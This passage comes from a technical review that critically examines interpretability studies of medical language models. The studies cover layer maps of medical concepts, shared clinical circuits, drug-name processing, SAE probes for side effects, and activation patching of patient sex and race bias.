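|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | 55.7% | 66.0% |
| No role and wrong specialty | No role, 50–20 | 64.3% | 77.8% |
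| Wrong and right specialty | Right specialty, 36–24 | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| Right specialty and no role | No role, 41–23 | 48.4% | 54.5% |

The overall agreement of 55.7 per cent is compatible with guessing (p = 0.13). Agreement rose to 76 per cent, or 38 of 50 judgements, among the quarter with the largest gaps in activation. The reported p-value of 0.0003 is too low because those 50 judgements are not independent: both raters saw the same pairs, and each case supplied three pairs. The analysis plan included breakdowns by comparison and by model, but not by the size of the gap. Vaidyanathan and colleagues excluded three cases after the raters complained about invented references.

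Agreement was highest when one answer came from the wrong specialist. In a case of back pain, for example, a rater objected that the wrong specialist's answer gave too much weight to cancer and blood disorders. Such an answer will contain fewer orthopaedic terms, which would lower its musculoskeletal score and also make an orthopaedic surgeon less likely to choose it. Counting the orthopaedic words in each answer might predict the raters' choices equally well, without using the model's activations.

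## Which layers hold ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs

Vaidyanathan and colleagues could detect an ICD chapter at almost every depth of a model, so their scores give little idea of which layers produce the information. Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, compared layers directly by mapping ages, symptoms, diseases, drugs and doses in five open models: Llama 3.3-70B, Gemma 3-27B, MedGemma-27B, Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained no dictionaries and examined nothing smaller than a whole layer, so their maps can show how a concept is spread across layers but not across the neurons within one.

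### Four ways to compare layers

To test whether related concepts have similar activations, they ran prompts such as "A patient has headache" and projected each layer's activations with UMAP. This method links every point to its nearest neighbours, then looks for a layout in far fewer dimensions that keeps neighbours together. Marinescu and colleagues used two dimensions for plots and 30 for measuring how well the prompts form groups. Each prompt gets a silhouette score:

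s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a prompt's average distance to the other prompts in its group, and b is its average distance to the prompts in the nearest other group. If "headache" averages a distance of 2 from the other neurological symptoms and 4 from the nearest other group, it scores 0.5. If the distances are 4 and 3, it scores −0.25, because it is closer to the wrong group. A layer's score is the average over its prompts. Ages don't form groups, so their score measured how closely each age and its 20 nearest neighbours in the plot follow a line.

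Gradient saliency measures how much a small change to a layer's weights would change the model's loss on a known answer. For age, the question was when someone legally becomes an adult, and the answer was 18.

Marinescu and colleagues lesioned, or ablated, a whole layer by replacing it with the identity function, which passes the residual stream on unchanged. GPT-4o then scored the damage to the model's answer from 1 (none) to 10 (gibberish).

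For activation patching, they used pairs of prompts. In the clean prompt, a 75-year-old has memory problems and the expected cause is dementia. In the corrupted prompt, the patient is 5 and the expected cause is epilepsy. They replaced one layer's attention and MLP outputs and computed

P = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

where LD is the model's score for "dementia" minus its score for "epilepsy". If LD is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one and 1 after patching, P is 3/6, or 0.5. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer.

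The methods used different prompts even for the same kind of knowledge. For age, UMAP used statements like "He is 20 years old", while lesioning used a question about how long people live around the world. Marinescu and colleagues reasonably argue that agreement between such different methods makes a result more credible. But when the methods disagree, the cause could be either the method or the prompt.

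### The map of Llama

| Knowledge | Layers on the Llama map | Layer with the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0–5 | 3 (straightness) |
| Symptoms | 0–9 and 15–40 | 63 (silhouette) |
| Diseases | 0–5, possibly 27–37 | 58 (silhouette) |
| Drugs | 15–45 | 75 by mechanism, 78 by specialty (silhouette) |
| Doses | 0–40, inconclusive | 79 (patching) |

Marinescu and colleagues conclude that Llama processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its 80 layers, but all its best silhouette scores are in the second half. The map omits these peaks because it marks the layers where the silhouette score rises fastest over a three-layer window. This is a reasonable way to look for the layers where a group forms. But if a group starts to form at layer 30 and is clearest at layer 63, it is misleading to say that the model stores it in the first half.

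In Qwen and GPT-OSS, most analyses instead pointed to the second half of the layers. Silhouette scores peak late in all three models, at layers 56 to 62 in Qwen and 30 to 33 of 36 in GPT-OSS, so the difference between the maps must come from where the scores rise or from the other methods.

For saliency, lesioning and patching, the map marks layers that score above the 75th percentile. This rule selects up to a quarter of the layers even if the differences between them are noise. If each method selected a quarter of the layers independently, at least one method would mark about 58 per cent of them (1 − 0.75³), or 46 of Llama's 80, and two or more would agree on about 12. Comparing the map with one whose layers were shuffled would show how much of the agreement exceeds chance.

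Lesioning also needs a non-medical control. If removing layer 2 makes the model answer every question with gibberish, its wrong answers about life expectancy don't show that layer 2 holds knowledge about age. Removing layers from either Gemma model severely damaged its answers, while Llama and GPT-OSS were much more robust. Repeating the test with geography questions would separate general damage from the loss of medical knowledge.

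The patching scores for doses have a more basic problem, which is that many fall far outside the normal range of 0 to 1. The best layers reached 2.64 ± 1.36 in Llama, 4.23 ± 11.04 in GPT-OSS and 7.33 ± 12.29 in Qwen. One likely cause is a small denominator. If LD is 1.0 on the clean prompt and 0.9 on the corrupted one, a patch that raises it to 1.6 gives a P of 7. The average over all of Llama's layers was 2.20, so patching a typical layer appeared to more than restore the answer. Scores like these can't show which layers hold information about doses.

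UMAP gave no usable measure for doses. Marinescu and colleagues ran 50 prompts with potassium chloride doses from 1,500 mg, which they call the recommended dose, to a deadly 20,000 mg. The activations formed two groups early in the network, but the groups did not match Llama's predictions of whether the patient would live or die. The researchers say they don't understand why. The groups may reflect how the tokenizer divides four-digit and five-digit numbers, but this has not been tested.

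The paper recommends that developers fine-tuning a model on medicine, or removing a bias from it, concentrate on the layers in its map. This advice was not tested, and in the Qwen models used in the steering experiments, the layers where a concept was readable were a poor guide to where steering worked.

On the Llama map, symptoms and drugs share layers 15 to 40, and ages, symptoms and diseases share layers 0 to 5. A later paper, *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), therefore overstates the findings when it describes the maps as demonstrating that specialised concepts "localize in distinct network layers".

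### How separate the groups are

The table gives each model's best silhouette, with the layer in brackets.

| Grouping | Llama | Gemma | MedGemma | Qwen | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 0.19 (63) | −0.10 (12) | −0.08 (12) | 0.24 (56) | 0.23 (31) |
| Diseases | 0.16 (58) | −0.01 (61) | −0.03 (61) | 0.21 (60) | 0.10 (32) |
| Drugs by mechanism | 0.07 (75) | 0.03 (45) | −0.01 (44) | 0.03 (62) | 0.07 (30) |
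| Drugs by specialty | 0.19 (78) | 0.05 (44) | 0.01 (45) | 0.06 (58) | 0.07 (33) |

A score of 1 would mean tight groups far apart, and the best result here is only 0.24. These scores are also the highest from dozens of layers, so chance has probably raised them. Llama's average over all layers is 0.08 for symptoms and 0.05 for diseases, and its symptom score at the last layer is −0.14.

The original activations may contain groups even if the silhouette scores are low, because UMAP changes distances. In the simulations of *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (2020), UMAP usually moved slightly separated groups closer together and widely separated groups further apart. Computing silhouette scores on the original activations would avoid this distortion.

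The samples may also be too small for UMAP. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), who introduced the method in *UMAP*, warn that it can find structure in noise, especially in small samples. *Algebraic Topology for Data Scientists* (2023) repeats their advice not to use it with fewer than 500 points. The potassium chloride analysis had 50 prompts, and the disease progression analysis had 36.

### Age and the break at 18

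Marinescu and colleagues varied the age from 1 to 100 in sentences about "he", "she" and "someone". In many of Llama's middle layers, the ages followed a curved path that differed between the sexes. At layer 37, a gap separated 17 from 18 in all three kinds of sentence. The researchers suggest that the model may treat minors as a separate group and could be biased towards them in other ways.

Their tables show an almost straight line for age at the best layers, although they conclude that models often encode age non-linearly. They fitted a linear regression of age on the UMAP coordinates and reported R², the share of the variation in age that the fit explains. R² was 0.98 or more at every model's best layer. Averaged over all layers, it was 0.98 for Llama and GPT-OSS, 0.93 for Qwen and 0.78 for both Gemma models. The clearest exceptions were at the last layer, where R² fell to 0.63 for Gemma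 and 0.59 ± 0.37 for Qwen.

But Llama's representation of age could be nearly linear and still have a real break at adulthood. If the ages were evenly spaced along a line except for an extra gap between 17 and 18 as wide as 20 ordinary years, R² would still be 0.97.

UMAP could also have created the gap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) describes suspected "tearing" of this kind in the activations of a network that processes radio signals. But if UMAP tore the line at random, the tear would have only a 1 in 99 chance of falling between 17 and 18. This argument is a little weaker because layer 37 had the largest gap of any layer, and the three kinds of sentence are too similar to count as independent tests. Even so, the gap probably reflects something in the model. Its true size is unknown, but one could estimate it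 by comparing the distance between 17 and 18 in the original activations with the distances between other neighbouring ages.

The curves may have little to do with age. The prompts differ only in a number, and language models seem to represent numbers in general along curves. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that the model GPT-J represents whole numbers as a helix, a line that coils with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On a helix with a period of 10, the ages 17 and 27 are closer together than they would be on a straight line. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found similar wave-like patterns for numbers in ordinary sentences across six models, and according to *Convergent Evolution* (2026) the same periods appear even in classical word embeddings. If a control with sentences such as "He has 20 apples" produced the same curve without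 the gap at 18, only the gap would be specific to age.

### Disease stages that seem to run in a circle

To study disease progression, Marinescu and colleagues wrote nine sentences, running from full health to death, for each of four diseases: Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, COVID-19 and COPD. In Llama's UMAP plots, late stages often curved back towards the healthy stage.

To measure this, they found which stage was closest to stage 1, excluding stage 2 because it is so similar. If the stages were in order, the answer would be 3. Llama came close at its best layer, averaging 3.25 over the four diseases, but its average over all layers was 6.17. Picking randomly from stages 3 to 9 would average 6, so the stages could be arranged in a circle or have no order at all. They seem more orderly near death, which is stage 9. The stage closest to it, excluding stage 8, averaged 6.11 in Llama,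 compared with 7 for perfect order and 4 for random picks.

The wording of the prompts may explain some of the circles. In Parkinson's disease, stage 7 was the closest to stage 1 at most layers. The prompt for stage 1 is "Someone is healthy with no symptoms" and the prompt for stage 7 is "Someone is unable to walk without assistance". Both use "Someone is", while stages 2 to 6 all begin with "Someone has" or "Someone experiences". The activations for stages 1 and 7 could be close because the sentences have the same form. Repeating the analysis with several paraphrases of each stage would test this.

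Marinescu and colleagues also report that the diseases share a healthy state in Llama, which they consider useful. But the stage 1 sentence is identical for COPD and Parkinson's disease, so the model has to produce the same activations for both. The researchers looked for diseases whose paths meet at an intermediate stage and found none.

### Drugs by specialty and by mechanism

In Llama, drugs grouped better by medical specialty (0.19 ± 0.13) than by mechanism of action (0.07 ± 0.08), but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The difference is 0.03 or less in Qwen, 0.02 in both Gemma models and zero in GPT-OSS. The claim that drugs group by specialty therefore has some support in Llama and very little in the other four models.

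Llama may still separate drugs by mechanism despite the lower score, because many specialties use drugs with several mechanisms and the silhouette compares each group with its nearest neighbour. Suppose beta blockers are at an average distance of 1 from each other, 1.2 from other heart drugs and 3 from drugs in the nearest other specialty. They score (1.2 − 1)/1.2, or 0.17, when grouped by mechanism and about 0.63 when grouped by specialty, even though the model in this example separates both, with mechanisms as subgroups of specialties. Other researchers have since studied drug classes more directly, with patching and probes.

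### What medical training changes

Comparing Gemma with MedGemma gives some idea of what extra medical training changes. Comparing Llama 3.3 with OpenBioLLM-70B is less suitable for this because OpenBioLLM-70B builds on the earlier Llama 3 70B, according to its developer, Saama AI Labs, in *Advancing Open-source Large Language Models in the Medical & Healthcare Domain*. Any difference from Llama 3.3 could come from medical training or from Meta's changes between versions.

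| Average over all layers | Gemma | MedGemma | Llama 3.3 | OpenBioLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, R² | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Symptoms, silhouette | −0.28 | −0.30 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Diseases, silhouette | −0.21 | −0.22 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Drugs by mechanism, silhouette | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Drugs by specialty, silhouette | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Medical training made almost no difference to Gemma on these measures. Gemma and MedGemma's best scores for symptoms and diseases are also close and occur at the same layers. The exception is age at the last layer, where R² is 0.63 ± 0.07 in Gemma and 0.90 ± 0.06 in MedGemma, though nobody has shown that medical training caused this difference. The two model families differ far more from each other than the medical models differ from their general counterparts. This could be due to architecture or original training, since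 the families differ in both.

In both Gemma models, the UMAP points for different prompts also collapse together around layer 20 and separate again in later layers. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that these middle layers may waste some of the model's capacity. However, later layers compute only from the activations of earlier ones, so the prompts could not separate again if every token's activations were the same for all prompts at layer 20. The information that distinguishes the prompts must still be there, in differences too small for UMAP to display or at tokens that the plot leaves out. The low average silhouettes of the Gemma models may partly reflect how UMAP handles these layers.

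### Circuits that several clinical tasks share

Layers are coarse units, each containing many attention heads and thousands of MLP neurons. In *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2025) looked for modular circuits among these components in JSL-MedLlama-3-8B, a version of Llama 3 8B with further medical training. A circuit is the set of components that contribute most to the model's answers on a task, and a modular circuit is a smaller group that recurs in the circuits of different tasks.

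Their method, ModCirc, first turns every task into multiple-choice questions, so that the answer is a single letter. It then estimates how patching each component would change the score of the correct letter. Running the model again for every component would take too long, so ModCirc uses a gradient:

effect ≈ gradient of the score × (patched value − clean value)

The method averages the gradient over several points between the two values, because a single gradient is accurate only for small changes. The ten components with the largest effects in each layer form the task's circuit. ModCirc keeps the parts that two circuits share and uses a small neural network to divide them into modules. GPT-4o-mini then describes each module's function based on the words that activate it most.

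He and colleagues used four training tasks to find the modules, including exam questions and matching symptoms to diagnoses. They evaluated the modules on four other tasks: finding details about medications, deciding whether a patient is taking a medication, working out which words refer to the same thing, and summarising research papers. A module's reusability score is the share of tasks whose circuits contain it. ModCirc scored 0.32 to 0.37, and the best of four simpler methods scored 0.17 to 0.21.

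The modules thus recur more often, but their functions seem no more consistent. The consistency score measures how well a module's description keeps the same meaning across tasks. ModCirc scored 0.26 to 0.40, compared with 0.26 to 0.39 for groups chosen at random from the shared parts of circuits. Reusability rose from about 0.20 to 0.40 as He and colleagues kept more components per layer, but larger circuits would overlap more even by chance.

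One module, which spans two layers, appears in the circuits for three of the four evaluation tasks, all except summarisation. Its description is "identifying and classifying biological entities and interactions, particularly in health and disease", which would fit almost any medical text. The descriptions of two other modules both refer to classifying conditions by their symptoms. One responds to words such as "runny nose", "fever" and "malaria", and the other to "cough", "stiffness" and chemotherapy regimens.

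Because every task has the same multiple-choice format, some of the shared components may only help the model choose an answer letter. This is a serious possibility because the circuits were selected for their effect on that letter. Testing the model on multiple-choice questions about history or sport would show which modules are specific to medicine.

He and colleagues tested ModCirc against known circuits in GPT-2 small. It recovered 23 of the 25 components earlier researchers had identified in a task like the "Alice and Bob" example, and 7 of 8 in a task on acronyms. These results are less impressive if most of the ten components kept per layer are attention heads, since GPT-2 small has only 12 heads in each layer.

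Mondorf et al. (2025) tested reuse more directly, in a model that performs ten simple operations on strings of text. Circuits for similar operations shared many components and worked on each other's tasks. The researchers could also combine circuits to perform more complex operations. He et al. did not test their medical modules in isolation like this, so it is unclear whether a "symptom" module could do its supposed job without the rest of the model.

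## Drug classes and side effects

The layer maps of Marinescu and colleagues gave only weak signs that drugs cluster by specialty, and they could not show how a model gets from a drug's name to what the drug does. Amoxicillin is a good example of why this is hard to study. It is a penicillin that treats ear and chest infections, kills bacteria by stopping them from building cell walls, and can cause diarrhoea, a rash or a severe allergic reaction. A model has to connect these facts to a name that its tokenizer often splits into pieces. One of the two tokenizers compared in *MedEIR* (2025) splits amoxicillin into "am", "ox", "ici" and "llin", while the other keeps it whole. None of the four pieces has a medical meaning, and the last split divides "-cillin", the ending that marks penicillins. In *An Information Extraction Study* (2023), two BERT tokenizers divided each word of a drug name into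 about four pieces on average.

A model that reads from left to right can't tell from "am" alone whether amoxicillin or amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, is coming, so researchers have to choose which token in a drug's name to study or how to combine several. A drug's brand name may also look nothing like its generic name, and *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (2025) cites a finding that popular models do worse when a question uses the brand name.

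### Where a model reads the name of a drug group

Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked for the layers and tokens that hold information about drug groups, such as vasoconstrictors, which narrow blood vessels. They took compounds and groups from a US National Library of Medicine list and wrote two-choice questions, such as whether ergotamine or Araldite (a brand of epoxy glue) is a vasoconstrictor. The list includes research compounds and other chemicals as well as approved drugs.

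OpenBioLLM-8B answered 92 per cent of the questions correctly, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 90 per cent, BioMistral-7B and Gemma3-4B 86 per cent each, and BioGPT 60 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Khwaja and colleagues chose the wrong answers at random, so a model could sometimes succeed by ruling out a compound that is obviously not a drug.

For activation patching, they paired each question with one about a different group, for which the other answer was correct. For example, replacing "vasoconstrictor agents" with "bronchoconstrictor agents" changed the correct answer from ergotamine to araldite. They copied activations from the first run into the second and scored the effect on the same scale as Marinescu and colleagues, where 1 means the answer was fully restored.

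In both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenBioLLM-8B, patching the tokens of the group's name in roughly the first ten of 32 layers changed the answer. The middle tokens had the largest effect, and the last token had much less. Patching a single MLP had almost no effect, so Khwaja and colleagues patched windows of about ten layers at once. The largest effect at the group's tokens then averaged 0.76, compared with 0.80 at the final token of the prompt. Patching windows this wide can't show which individual layers are responsible.

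They conclude that early layers play a key role in storing knowledge of drug groups, and contrast this with earlier work by Meng and colleagues, who traced general facts to the last token of the subject's name. But the pattern could simply reflect where the two prompts differ. Before the first layer, a token's activation is only its embedding, so patching the tokens that differ puts the original word back into the question. "Agents" is the same in both prompts, so patching it has no effect until attention has copied in information from the tokens before it.

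The two prompts also contain the same drugs. Anything the model computes about ergotamine from its name alone is identical in both runs, so patching can't detect it. The experiment shows where the model processes the name of the group, but provides little evidence about where it stores the fact that ergotamine narrows blood vessels. To find that, researchers would need to keep the question the same and change the drug.

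### Can a probe read the group from one token?

Khwaja and colleagues also trained probes on two pairs of opposing drug classes. Alpha-agonists activate a type of adrenaline receptor and alpha-antagonists block it, while stimulants and depressants have opposite effects on the central nervous system. The researchers wrote 300 prompts for each group and trained probes either on single tokens from the group's name or on the sum of all its tokens. The table shows test results before the first layer.

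| Model | Pair | Single token, accuracy | Single token, AUC | Summed tokens, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Alpha-agonists and antagonists | 52% | 0.56 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Stimulants and depressants | 63% | 0.73 | 100% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Alpha-agonists and antagonists | 55% | 0.61 | 100% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Stimulants and depressants | 64% | 0.74 | 100% |

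The results were similar in later layers. Khwaja and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a drug group is distributed over the tokens of its name and is already present in the embeddings.

The probes can't support that conclusion, because each group always appears under the same name, so the summed activation for "adrenergic alpha-agonists" before the first layer is essentially the same list of numbers in every prompt. A probe could separate any two phrases this way, including "red apples" and "green apples", without any information about their meaning.

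The wording also explains the poor results for single tokens. "Adrenergic alpha-" comes before "agonists" or "antagonists", and Llama processes text from left to right, so the activations for the earlier tokens can't differ between the two groups and the probe can only guess. If one token in five differs and the probe guesses on the other four, its accuracy will be 60 per cent, even though that one token is enough to tell the groups apart.

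A stronger test would use names the probe had not seen, for example by checking whether a probe trained on "beta blockers" also detects "beta-adrenergic antagonists". Khwaja and colleagues studied drug groups, not individual drugs, and did not identify the attention heads or circuits that combine the tokens into a concept.

### How much the end of a drug's name reveals

Many drug names have standard endings that indicate the drug's class, so a model could infer that ampicillin is an antibiotic without knowing anything specific about it. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 653 drugs from an American Medical Association list and replaced the beginning of each name, the ending or both with invented syllables. For example, ampicillin became "dimicillin" when only the beginning was replaced and "dimiglimto" when both parts were.

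In the main test, a model chose between the correct class definition, two wrong definitions and "non-existent drug". Mo and colleagues measured how much of the model's response came from the ending:

affix score = (p_ending − p_neither) / (p_full − p_neither)

Each p is the probability of the correct definition when the model is given only the real ending, neither real part, or the full real name. If these are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9, the ending's score is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75. The beginning of the name has a similar score. Any remaining effect of the full name depends on having both parts together.

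| Main source of the response | OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Ending | 120 drugs | 206 drugs |
| Both parts together | 115 | 157 |
| Beginning | 11 | 9 |
| Mixed | 23 | 31 |
| No reliable signal | 384 | 250 |

For the drugs in the last row, OLMo chose the correct definition only 24 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would. The ending mattered less when the researchers asked whether a drug was suitable for a particular condition. In the multiple-choice test, OLMo's answers tended to depend more on the ending for drugs that were rarer in the training text.

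Similar endings can also lead a model to confuse real drugs. OLMo described antazoline, an antihistamine, as a drug that narrows blood vessels, which is what naphazoline does. Mo and colleagues found no significant link between a model's reliance on the ending and how the tokenizer split the name.

They then patched single tokens from prompts with a real ending into prompts without one. In OLMo and Qwen, the effect was strongest at the last token of the drug's name in about layers 2 to 10, and at the final token of the prompt in later layers. They repeated the multiple-choice experiment on Meditron3-7B, a medical version of Qwen. The largest increase in the probability of the correct answer was 0.004 at the first token of the name, 0.02 at the middle tokens, 0.09 at the second-to-last and 0.18 at the last.

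This seems to contradict the importance of middle tokens in the Llama experiment, but both results could arise because patching first has an effect where the prompts start to differ. Mo and colleagues changed the end of the name, whereas the prompts about "vasoconstrictor agents" and "bronchoconstrictor agents" differ earlier.

Drugs for which the model depends on the full name provide better evidence that it combines tokens. For these drugs, patching in one token's activation from a prompt with the full name had a larger effect than patching it in from a prompt with only the real ending. That activation must therefore have contained information from both parts of the name. By the early to middle layers, the model has gathered at least some of the meaning of a multi-token name into one token.

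Mo and colleagues also found a direction that controls whether OLMo infers a drug class from the ending of an invented name. Steering along this direction at layer 8 made the model reject 84 per cent of the names it had strongly accepted. Steering the other way made it accept 76 per cent of those it had strongly rejected, while random directions had almost no effect. This shows that the model can use the direction, but the direction represents how readily the model infers a class from the ending, not any particular class.

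### Predicting side effects with sparse features

A drug's side effects are harder to infer from its name than its class is. In *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge*, Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features contain information about side effects. They ran drug names through the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B and decomposed the activations after layer 9 with a GemmaScope dictionary of 131,072 features.

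Drug names vary in how many tokens they contain, so each feature's value for a drug was its highest strength across the name's tokens. If a feature had strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 4 on the four tokens of amoxicillin, its value for the drug would be 4. This gives every drug a list of the same length, but it discards which token activated the feature, so the method can't show how a concept is distributed over tokens.

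A logistic regression then predicted whether each drug causes a given side effect. Its L1 penalty sets most weights to zero, and such a classifier can generally keep no more features than it has training examples. The kidney injury classifier must therefore have used fewer than a hundred of the 131,072 features.

The labels come from a reference set of 399 pairs of drugs and side effects. Of these, 165 are known reactions, and the compilers found no evidence of a reaction for the other 234. The table includes counts from *Generalized enrichment analysis improves the detection of adverse drug events*, which matched 374 of the pairs to standard drug codes.

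| Side effect | Drugs that cause it | Other drugs | AUC with SAE features | p-value against prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 23 | 59 | 0.957 | 0.001 |
| Acute liver injury | 79 | 33 | 0.902 | 0.789 |
| Heart attack | 33 | 61 | 0.954 | <0.001 |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 24 | 62 | 0.963 | <0.001 |

For the prompting baseline, Berkowitz and colleagues asked Gemma whether the drug was known to cause the condition and used the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The SAE classifier did significantly better for every side effect except liver injury. The researchers had not tried to find the best prompt, however. The classifier also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, so some of the gap may come from learning what the reference set counts as a reaction.

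They also trained small neural networks on the raw activations and found no significant difference from the SAE classifier. They take this as a sign that the SAE loses little information, but the networks are a weak baseline because each had ten hidden neurons and about 36,000 weights to learn from roughly a hundred drugs or fewer. A logistic regression on the raw activations would be a fairer comparison. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues found no overall advantage for SAE features. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues report in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* that SAE features beat both raw activations and word counts on safety-critical tasks.

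The networks improved steadily up to about layer 9 and then levelled off. The SAE classifiers also performed similarly at layers 9, 20 and 31. Gemma may assemble drug names from their pieces in the early layers, as OLMo and Qwen seem to do, which could explain the early improvement, but Berkowitz and colleagues did not test this.

### Side effects or drug classes

A classifier can predict many side effects from the drug's class alone. According to *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, the reference set has 181 drugs from groups such as antibiotics, antidepressants and blood-pressure drugs. Drugs from the same class often share a label. For liver injury, the positive examples include ofloxacin, ciprofloxacin, norfloxacin, levofloxacin, trovafloxacin and gemifloxacin, while gatifloxacin is a negative example.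 A classifier that used a feature responding to "floxacin" would label six of these seven drugs correctly without any information about the liver.

Berkowitz and colleagues split the drugs at random into training and test sets, so most of these antibiotics would usually be in the training set when the classifier predicted the others. Holding out whole classes of drugs would show whether the classifier could recognise liver toxicity in an unfamiliar type of drug. The researchers could also train a classifier on only the letters of the drugs' names. If it did almost as well, the high AUCs would be poor evidence that the features represent side effects.

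In a brief manual review, Berkowitz and colleagues judged only 46.6 per cent of the selected features to be even somewhat related to science. One feature in the kidney-injury classifier has the label "references to footwear or ankle attributes". Berkowitz and colleagues speculate that it reflects conditions affecting mobility or circulation, which can be relevant to kidney health. It could also respond to a word fragment that several of the drug names share, or separate this small group of drugs by chance.

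The label may be wrong too. It comes from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, where language models write the descriptions. On Neuronpedia's page for another layer-9 feature of the same model, the descriptions have no accuracy scores and the example passages come from general text. A feature could be most active on shoes in that text and still respond to something different in drug names. Measuring the feature's activation on each token of each drug name would help show whether the label fits.

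Even if every label were correct, a classifier's need for several features would not show that Gemma divides one concept of kidney toxicity among them. Drugs can harm the kidneys in different ways. Ibuprofen can reduce their blood supply, while gentamicin, an antibiotic, can poison their cells. A classifier could therefore predict kidney injury well by adding up features for different drug classes, even if Gemma had no general concept of kidney toxicity.

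Like any probe, the classifier also can't show that Gemma uses these features when it answers questions about side effects, and Berkowitz and colleagues did not alter the features inside the model. They could test this by setting the kidney features to zero while Gemma answers the question used in the prompting baseline. If the probability of "Yes" fell for drugs that damage the kidneys, but Gemma's answers about liver injury stayed the same, that would be good evidence that it uses those features to judge kidney risk.

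## Patient sex and race, misleading hints and reasoning errors

Researchers have also edited models' activations to study how they encode a patient's sex and race, wrong hints in exam questions, and errors in reasoning. The results give some evidence of how concentrated each encoding is, but a failed edit is much harder to interpret than a successful one.

### Changing a patient's sex at one layer

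In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct for vignettes, short descriptions of invented patients with a given disease. They used ten prompts, each run 100 times. Women made up 98 per cent of the invented patients with sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs) and 94 per cent of those with multiple sclerosis. In American studies, the real shares are about 64 and 76 per cent.

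To find out where the model represents sex, they ran the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the MLP output for the word "Male" at each layer. They then patched this output into the vignette prompt, one token and one layer at a time, and computed

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability that the model writes "Male" for the patient's gender. If a patch raises it from 0.1 to 0.55, the score is 0.5.

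The score, averaged over six diseases, was highest at layer 18, on the last token of the disease's name. At its natural strength, the patch didn't change the patient's sex in the sarcoidosis and multiple sclerosis vignettes, but at double strength or more, it made every patient male. The text remained about as fluent as before.

The activations for some disease names also encode patient sex. When Ahsan and colleagues scaled up the activation for "prostate" from a prompt about prostate cancer and patched it in, every patient became male. The same patch changed the pronoun in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers. Without scaling, the activation for "preeclampsia", a disorder of pregnancy, raised the share of women in colon cancer vignettes from 8 to 96 per cent.

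Ahsan and colleagues conclude that information about gender is highly localized, which is reasonable for layers and tokens, since a patch at one layer and one token was enough. But each patch replaces the whole MLP output, which contains thousands of numbers, so the experiment can't show how many neurons or features carry the information. The experiment also shows where an inserted signal is effective, which may not be where the model normally stores a patient's sex. A more direct test would be to remove the difference between "Male" and "Female" at layer 18 and check whether the bias disappears.

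### Is race more spread out?

In the same model's vignettes, 69 per cent of sarcoidosis patients were Black and 74 per cent of hepatitis B patients were Asian, compared with about 38 and 21 per cent in American data. Ahsan and colleagues tried to change the patient's race by patching either a single layer at up to five times natural strength or up to eleven neighbouring layers at natural strength. The table gives the largest share of vignettes in which each method produced the intended race.

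| Disease | Intended race | One layer | Several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B | Black | 88% | 73% |
| Hepatitis B | White | 54% | 61% |
| Hepatitis B | Hispanic | 99% | 98% |
| Sarcoidosis | Asian | 92% | 84% |
| Sarcoidosis | White | 61% | 70% |
| Sarcoidosis | Hispanic | 96% | 98% |

They conclude that race is more dispersed than gender because patching several layers worked better on average. The full results are less clear, since patching one layer was enough to make nearly all patients Hispanic, and only the patches for white patients improved much with extra layers.

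Adding layers could make a patch much less effective. For Black patients with hepatitis B, patching layer 4 alone at natural strength gave a share of 72 per cent. Adding the layer on either side reduced this to 8 per cent, and patching the widest window brought it back to 73 per cent. If the model simply spread race over neighbouring layers, the share should have risen more steadily as layers were added. Race was harder to control than sex in this experiment, but that is only weak evidence that its encoding is more distributed over layers.

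Patching also changed clinical predictions. Ahsan and colleagues took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, replaced the gendered words with neutral ones, and patched in "Male" or "Female" at the last token of the prompt. Averaged over four prompts, the model predicted a risk of depression 3.5 ± 2.2 percentage points more often with "Female" than with "Male". In a similar experiment on race, the rate was 8.25 ± 5.8 points higher for Black patients than for white ones. Stating the patient's sex or race in words instead gave differences in the same direction, of 3.6 points for sex and 4.3 for race.

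They also tested whether patching changed where the correct diagnosis appeared in a ranked list. Its average position differed by 0.24 places between men and women and by 0.08 places between Black and white patients. Both differences were statistically significant over 500 lists, but each comparison used only one case, so the result may not hold for other patients.

### A feature for race that also responds to cocaine

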